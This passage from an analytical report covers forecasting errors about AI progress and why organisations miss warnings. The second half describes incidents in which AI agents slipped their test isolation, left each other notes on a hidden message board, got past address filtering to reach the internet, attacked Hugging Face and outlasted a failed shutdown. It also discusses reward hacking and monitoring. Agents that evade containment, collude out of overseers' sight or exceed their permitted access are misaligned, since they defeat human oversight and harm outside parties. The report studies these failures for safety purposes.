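Forecasters often recorded their reasons as well as their numbers, and four mistakes recur in those reasons. Forecasters underestimated exponential growth, measured progress on the wrong scale or from the wrong starting point, expected a recent acceleration to fade, or gave too little weight to self-interested or unfamiliar sources.

### Underestimating exponential growth

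Exponential-growth bias is the tendency to expect a quantity that multiplies at a steady rate to grow by a steady amount instead. Wagenaar and Sagaria measured it in 1975 by asking people to continue rising series by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the result. If each step of the true series multiplies it by e^b, people continued it as though each step multiplied it by

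α × e^(βb)

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2.

Suppose a quantity doubles every month. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, people would expect it to grow by about 15% a month. After five months it would be 32 times as large, but they would expect it to have only doubled. As the title of the 1978 paper says, seeing more of the series didn't help.

The bias also appeared outside the laboratory, during the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that the average answers formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Respondents underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*,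 Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential curves.

Knowing about the bias isn't enough to prevent it. In one experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of one group and 91% of another thought that other people would underestimate the number of cases, and then most of them underestimated it themselves. Stating growth as a doubling time reduced the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), logarithmic charts, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line, also made estimates much more accurate.

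AI forecasters have had this kind of help, since METR publishes doubling times and logarithmic charts. Their errors were much smaller than those in the 1975 experiments. In spring 2026, the expert panel's median forecast was that the 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December. At the recent doubling time of 4.2 months, it would double twice, to 6 hours, so the experts expected about 60% of the doublings that the recent trend implied. Someone with a β of 0.2 would have forecast 2 hours. Superforecasters expected AI revenue to triple in 2026 after it had more than quadrupled in 2025, which is at most 80% of the previous year's doublings. With a β of 0.2, they would have forecast about $40 billion instead of $90 billion.

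The bias also can't explain why the Metaculus forecasters of 2019 expected computing power to grow faster than it did. It may have had more influence on people who followed AI casually. Those who saw a plateau in GPT-5 should have expected the time horizon to grow only about 1.4-fold in that step, a pace that would more than triple it in a year. Hardly any of these people wrote down a number, so nobody can check whether the bias misled them.

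### The wrong scale or the wrong starting point

Forecasters who extend a trend have to choose how to measure it and where to start. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the best score was 2% in November 2024, 24% a month later when OpenAI announced o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A forecast made then for nine months ahead would depend heavily on both choices.

The simplest method is a straight line. The score rose 16.7 points in the year after o3, so nine more months would add 12.5 points and give 53%. But a straight line eventually goes above 100%, which no score can. Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the score as a fraction, the odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are

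ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. If they rise in a straight line, the odds grow by the same factor every month. When the score rose from 24% to 40.7% in a year, the odds rose from 0.32 to 0.69, a factor of 2.17. Nine more months at that rate would multiply the odds by 2.17^0.75 = 1.79, which gives odds of 1.23 and a score of 55%.

The starting point matters more than the scale here. Extrapolating from 2% gives a forecast of 68% with a straight line and 89% with log-odds. From 24%, the two methods give similar forecasts, because log-odds rise almost linearly with the score in the middle of the range. Starting from 2% treats o3's jump as part of normal progress, while starting from 24% treats it as a one-off. Neither choice was obviously wrong in December 2025.

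Todd reports a score of 94% for September 2026, so all four methods seem to have been too cautious, three of them by a lot. But the benchmark had changed in the meantime.

### Were the FrontierMath scores comparable?

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Costa argues that when a benchmark changes, forecasters need to link the old and new versions through systems tested on both, instead of joining the two sets of scores directly. The audit doesn't cover FrontierMath, but the exercise above breaks this rule.

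In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in FrontierMath's main set and removed another 5, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. On Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems, GPT-5.5's score rose from about 35% to 72.5%.

The older scores are also hard to compare with one another. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI tested o3 with its own method and on 180 problems instead of the later 290. Epoch AI also gave models ten times as much text to work with from November 2025.

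Dividing an old score by 172/300, the share of sound problems, gives a rough estimate of the score on the corrected test. This assumes that models got no credit for the 128 flawed problems, but would have solved the same share of them as of the others if those had been corrected. The 40.7% then becomes 71%, the 24% becomes 42%, and the 2% becomes 3.5%.

| Starting point | Method | Forecast from published scores | Forecast after rough correction |
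|---|---|---|---|
| 24%, December 2024 | Straight line | 53% | 93% |
| 24%, December 2024 | Log-odds | 55% | 86% |
| 2%, November 2024 | Straight line | 68% | 118% (impossible) |
| 2%, November 2024 | Log-odds | 89% | 98% |

After the correction, 94% falls between the two log-odds forecasts. The straight line from 24% comes closest, but only by luck, because it would reach 100% by the end of 2026. Most of the apparent error may therefore have come from the flawed problems rather than the choice of scale or starting point.

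The correction is crude. On Tier 4, the same method would have raised GPT-5.5's score only to about 57%, well short of 72.5%, though that set is small. The correction fits an earlier result better. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts, and that each doubling of attempts added less. Between them, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The same share of problems later needed no correction, so the ceiling may have come largely from errors in the test, though the match could be a coincidence.

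Two scores on the corrected test give a better idea of the pace. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the record was 94% three months later. The odds of a correct answer rose about 2.3-fold over those three months. The log-odds line starting at 2% implies a 2.25-fold rise over the same period, and the one starting at 24% implies only a 1.2-fold rise. This favours counting o3's jump as part of the trend, but the evidence is weak because the two scores differ by only about 20 problems.

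The flawed problems also make it harder to say who forecast 2025 well. Early that year, the median of 15 forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 65.7%, far above the outcome of 40.7%. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted 40%. If the corrected figure was really about 71%, the Metaculus forecasters better predicted how good AI would be at mathematics, even though the AI Digest's forecast was closer to the uncorrected score.

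Costa found that the choice of scale also affects comparisons between other tests. Across six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, a gain of one percentage point on MMLU went with a gain of 1.31 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gain of one unit went with a gain of 0.98. The nearly equal gains in log-odds favour that scale, although Costa warns that six systems are too few to settle the question and that the two tests differ in more than difficulty.

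METR's time horizons have a similar problem. Seven systems have results on both the original test and its January 2026 revision, and each doubling on the original corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revision (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Switching tests would therefore shorten a seven-month doubling time to about 5.8 months, even with the same models. Anyone who combined original-test results for early models with revised-test results for later ones could mistake this for an acceleration.

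### Expecting an acceleration to fade

In early 2025, Todd compromised between the old trend and the faster one. He adds that he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration. The statistical reason for such a compromise is regression to the mean. An unusually fast stretch is probably partly luck, so the next will usually be slower.

How far a forecaster should shift towards a faster trend depends on how noisy the measurements are. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to doubling times of 7 and 4.2 months. Measured growth is typically off by a factor of 1.5 either way, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. After six months, the slower trend predicts 1.8-fold growth and the faster one 2.7-fold. A measurement of exactly 2.7-fold would raise the probability of the faster trend only from 50% to 62%. If measured growth exactly matches the faster trend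 after a full year, the probability is 87%.

By this calculation, Todd's compromise was sensible in early 2025, but by spring 2026 the expert panel had much less reason to stay with the old trend. The revenue forecasts, which assumed that growth would slow, are another example.

The explanation doesn't fit the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which were too high, or Rémi Coulom's ten-year estimate for Go, which he made before progress sped up. It also rests mostly on forecasters' accounts of their own thinking, and Todd wrote his after he knew the results.

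### Discounting interested and unfamiliar sources

A claim should change a forecast only if the source would be less likely to make it when it is false. Companies that promise a product in five years lose little by being wrong, so many that won't deliver would still make the promise. Suppose 90% of companies that will succeed make such a promise, and so do 60% of those that won't. Hearing the promise then multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, which raises a 5% chance to about 7%.

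A company has much more to lose by booking a public match a few weeks away than by promising a result years away. If 90% of companies with a winning program would book such a match, but only 10% of those without one, the booking raises the odds that the company has a winning program ninefold, which turns a 5% chance into 32%. The superforecaster who put AlphaGo's chance at 5–10% treated DeepMind's decision more like a long-range promise, which is what Ford and Lyft made about driverless cars.

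People had good reason to doubt OpenAI's early scores on FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems. A comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI's announcements gave two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test gave o3-mini 11%, and the commenter said the public could not get the higher performance from the model.

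Doubting o3's high score should not have made anyone expect slower progress. A forecaster who thought the real score was 10% would have seen a steeper rise to 40.7% during 2025. On the published scores, extending the log-odds line to September 2026 gives 73% when it starts from 10%, compared with 55% when it starts from 24%. Someone who doubts a company's score needs to replace it with a better estimate and recalculate the trend.

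Later, outsiders could check such scores. Epoch AI withholds some problems or their solutions from OpenAI, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on those problems with scores on the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those OpenAI had not. Neither difference was statistically significant, so OpenAI's access was no longer a strong reason to dismiss its models' scores.

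Ignoring unfamiliar sources, as happened with DeepSeek, is harder to defend because people often do it without looking at the evidence. It saves time, since nobody can read every company's papers, and a source's track record helps readers interpret what it publishes. But relying on familiar sources is risky even when they are good. Costa found that 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in the audit (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Forecasts built on those results can agree and still share the same mistake.

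### Were the forecasters biased, or did the trend change?

Forecasters may also have used sound methods just before the trend changed. If the slower trend from before reasoning models had continued, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have risen from 136.6 in September 2024 to about 140 in April 2025. That April, o3 scored 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5), and extending the older trend more carefully would not have closed the gap.

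An analyst can separate the two explanations by comparing the forecast with what a simple rule would have predicted from the data available that day. The difference between the forecast and the rule's prediction reflects the forecaster's judgement, while the difference between the rule's prediction and the outcome reflects noise or a change of trend. The analyst must choose the rule by testing it on earlier data, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that makes the forecasters look better or worse. The choice determines how we judge the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours, which fits METR's original trend but is far below the 6 hours implied by the faster one.

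Respondents' written reasons also help identify errors of judgement. On Cybench, some respondents hadn't extrapolated at all and just thought the test was hard, so their errors can't be blamed on a change in trend.

Experiments could test the biases more directly. Researchers could show people real AI scores up to a certain date, with names removed to prevent recognition, and ask them to forecast later scores. Half the participants would see an ordinary chart and the rest a logarithmic one. If only those with ordinary charts forecast too little growth, exponential-growth bias would be the likely cause. To test for source discounting, researchers could attribute the same claim to a well-known American company for some readers and an unfamiliar Chinese one for others.

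To test whether people are too quick to expect an acceleration to fade, researchers would also need to know how often accelerations last. They could estimate this by collecting many past data series from AI and other technologies, marking each point where growth sped up by a set amount, and recording whether the faster growth lasted over the following year. If it usually faded, the forecasters who expected the 2024 acceleration to fade were following a good rule that happened to fail in that case.

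## Why do organisations fail to act on warnings, and do post-mortems help?

People at Microsoft and OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the chatbot and agent incidents, so better forecasting would not have prevented them. Sociologists have studied similar failures in mines, leisure centres and spacecraft since the 1970s, and two of their accounts are useful here.

### Turner's incubation period

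The British sociologist Barry Turner compared the official inquiries into three disasters in a 1976 paper, then extended the work in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). One of the disasters was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of waste from a coal mine slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Turner found that each disaster had an incubation period, in which everyone missed or misread a growing number of events that contradicted their beliefs about the danger.

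He gave several reasons for this. Insiders share a belief that hides the danger, and they dismiss complaints from outsiders who seem to know less. The relevant facts are spread among people who don't talk to one another. Work on a clear problem can also distract people from a vaguer but more serious one.

Bing fits this account well. An outsider complained about Sydney roughly eleven weeks before the launch, and the complaint seems to have gone no further than a support forum.

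The Hugging Face breach fits even better. OpenAI's staff believed that agents in separate test environments were isolated. OpenAI has since found that an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, the company's internal service for downloading software, on 20 April, 82 days before the breach. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. The outage that began late on 4 July then acted as a decoy. Security staff repaired the damage they could see, but rebuilding the service also wiped the agents' message board, which was the best evidence of the larger problem.

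Turner's account doesn't explain warnings that people understood and overruled, such as the emails to OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring. It hardly applies to the GPT-4o update either, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and no series of strange events preceded it. AI also differs from a coal tip because training can make the hazard worse while it goes unnoticed. In one training run that contributed to OpenAI's research model, there was a sharp rise in how often agents improperly shared data with one another.

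### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. Many people had concluded that the managers knowingly took a risk to keep to their schedule.

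Engineers first found O-ring damage in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed it, decided the safety margin was large enough, and continued flying. When worse damage appeared, they analysed that too and widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before, but at the start hardly anyone would have accepted the final level of damage.

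OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a hacking test continue looks similar, because staff were used to alarms from such tests. The company also says that reward hacking is a common problem and that it has patched the vast majority of cases, so each new case may have seemed routine. But Vaughan traced years of formal reviews in which engineers accepted more and more damage. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI reviewed the late-May observation and accepted it, and the staff on call in June may never have heard of it. Microsoft's case is even less similar, since the executive in charge of Sydney believed there had been no complaints and so could not have grown used to them.

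Vaughan's account of the evening before the Challenger launch also resembles what happened with GPT-4o. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. When managers asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness", and the launch went ahead. OpenAI's testers likewise said that the new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, while figures from the A/B test showed that users liked it. OpenAI had a better excuse than NASA, because its testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, whereas Boisjoly had named the part that would fail.

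### What went wrong repeatedly

In the Bing and Hugging Face cases, nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the warning. Microsoft's support agent didn't recognise the product, and OpenAI's late-May observation never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond when agents misbehave and who may pause, stop or restart the agents' work, which suggests that not everyone knew this before.

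OpenAI also had no threshold for stopping a test, so on 27 June on-call staff had to judge on the spot whether agents passing notes was serious enough to end one. A company can work out a threshold beforehand by dividing the cost of a pause by the cost of an incident. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability that it will prevent an incident is above that ratio. If a pause costs $1 million and a breach would cost $100 million, the threshold is 1%, so OpenAI's staff could have thought a breach very unlikely and still have had good reason to pause.

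Schedules tend to take priority over concerns that nobody has measured, because only the schedules come with dates and costs. OpenAI's executives answered the employees' emails by pointing to the release dates, and Microsoft was racing Google. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns from its own researchers. The company had been through a very public breach by then, which probably made it much easier for the researchers to get a hearing than it would have been in the spring.

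Finally, warnings stayed inside one team. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, meaning that dividing work among specialists keeps information from spreading even when nobody is trying to hide it. OpenAI acknowledges that misbehaving agents don't fit neatly into its safety or security categories. A security engineer may see only a compromised server and fix it, while the alignment researchers who would recognise the agents' behaviour never hear about it. Forwarding every unusual report to everyone would bury the important ones, as happened before Pearl Harbor.

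### Did government briefings reach people who could act?

Anthropic's private warnings about Mythos reached senior officials with the authority to give orders, but people with less money and less information had to do much of the work. CISA, for example, was short of staff and slow to get access to the model. Local water and power companies have to install their own security updates, regardless of what federal officials know.

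The briefings also came too late to fix this. A cabinet member who learns of a threat in late March can call a meeting in April but can't rebuild an agency by then. The time to prepare was the previous year, when the evidence was public and some officials believed AI was reaching a plateau. That belief is a good example of what Turner described.

### Do debriefs improve performance?

The best-known evidence on debriefs is *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), a meta-analysis in which Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined results from earlier studies, covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants. People who held debriefs did better on average than those who didn't, by 0.67 standard deviations (d = 0.67). The standard deviation measures how much results vary within a group.

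If results follow a bell curve, an average performer with debriefs does better than 75% of those without. The paper's claim that debriefs improve effectiveness by about 25% probably comes from this gain of 25 percentile points, from the 50th to the 75th. The figure doesn't mean 25% more output. A randomly chosen performer with debriefs would beat a randomly chosen one without about 68% of the time.

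The effect was similar for teams and individuals, in simulations and real work, and in medicine and other fields. However, the samples averaged only 46 people. Such studies also mostly involve tasks that people repeat, such as training exercises, so participants soon get another attempt and can see whether they have improved.

Rare events don't provide such feedback. Suppose 2% of large AI tests end in a serious breach and good post-mortems halve that to 1%. A study would need about 2,300 tests with post-mortems and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No company will have enough breaches to find out this way. The research on debriefs therefore supports reviewing frequent events, such as security alerts, near misses and practice emergencies, much more strongly than holding an occasional large post-mortem.

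NASA's history is also discouraging. After Challenger, a presidential commission investigated thoroughly, and NASA redesigned the joint that had failed. Engineers then got used to a different problem, foam breaking off the fuel tank during launch. In 2003 damage from one piece destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed another seven astronauts. The investigation board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster.

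OpenAI's reviews before the breach had the same weakness. After GPT-4o, it added tests for sycophancy, and after a model escaped to post on GitHub, it built a monitor for that kind of use. Both changes were sensible, but in July 2026 the company was still running dangerous tests that nobody was watching closely.

### What OpenAI changed after the breach

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which helps explain why companies might be tempted to skip it.

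The most important change shifted the burden of proof. When the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers in effect had to prove that flying was unsafe.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, but its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

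An incident on 20 September soon tested the new rules. An agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In July, nearly 12 days had passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first steps to stop their tests. OpenAI's response in September was therefore about 100 times faster, but much slower than the half-hour rule required.

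OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. It assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, although OpenAI's agents had already got around similar restrictions in May and July. It also assumed that monitoring would catch the model if it did get through, and that assumption held. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as a goal OpenAI was still working towards.

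OpenAI's second pause lasted until 1 October. Its most advanced training now runs offline, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes and gives staff another 30 to decide, so stopping could still take about an hour. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own systems, and the design of the shutdown that failed in September presumably looked sound too.

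### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the breach on its premises. Wijk and colleagues describe the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and later extended it to six days. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

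They also worked without the research model, which accounted for 95% of the agents (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the team didn't believe the model had deceived them but couldn't be sure (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

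The most serious restriction was that the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. The investigators could study why agents joined the attack, but not why staff let the tests continue, so OpenAI wrote the only detailed official account of the missed warnings. In it, the company admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach, and says it is still reviewing its procedures.

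Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their admission makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows that depending on a company's goodwill can influence an investigation.

METR has proposed a more thorough process, according to The Decoder. AI companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

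### What companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The next table applies both deadlines to the Hugging Face breach, which began on 11 July, as if each event had been reportable.

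| What OpenAI's staff knew | Date | Report due under a 72-hour rule | Report due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team had seen agents exchange messages and use the internet | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| A security alert led to the message board | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had taken control of an internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

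Either rule would have produced a report of the May warning before the breach, but only the 72-hour rule would have done so for the June and July warnings. Both rules apply, however, only to events that count as incidents. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The May and June events would probably not have qualified, and even the breach might not have.

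European law may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. Extending these laws to near misses would give more early warning than shortening the deadlines, provided the agency receiving the reports had staff who could understand them.

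### Company-led or compulsory review?

The best argument for company-led review is speed. OpenAI published a detailed technical report 36 days after announcing that its models were responsible, whereas a major air-accident investigation often takes a year or more. In that time, an AI company may have replaced the model and most of its safeguards. Company staff also know the systems, and they may speak more freely to colleagues than to officials. Legal risk gives companies a reason to be less frank. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week the company published its findings.

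However, a company can decide what to examine and when to publish. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the wiki incident quiet while it dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct what happened from public traces, but not why staff ignored a warning. For example, the AI Incident Database records that researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the agents' activity in September.

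A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for access and editorial independence like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board is separate from the aviation regulator and can demand evidence. Airlines and manufacturers provide experts to help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis itself. It doesn't assign legal blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which partly addresses the concern about candour.

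The air-accident model would need changes for AI. Air-accident investigators have standard flight recorders and decades of experience with similar aircraft, while few people outside the AI companies could investigate an incident involving 1,200 agents. Outside investigators would also need access to valuable trade secrets. Even so, an agency could hire people with the right skills and impose the same rules on every company, so that the most open company wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Cotra also told Axios that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly".

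A company can establish the basic facts within days, and an independent body can then investigate the most serious cases, including managers' decisions. Compulsion matters most for investigating those decisions, because they are what a company has the strongest reason to leave out of its own review.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work on its premises, with procedures for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. The arrangement is a clear improvement on a six-day visit, but it is still voluntary.
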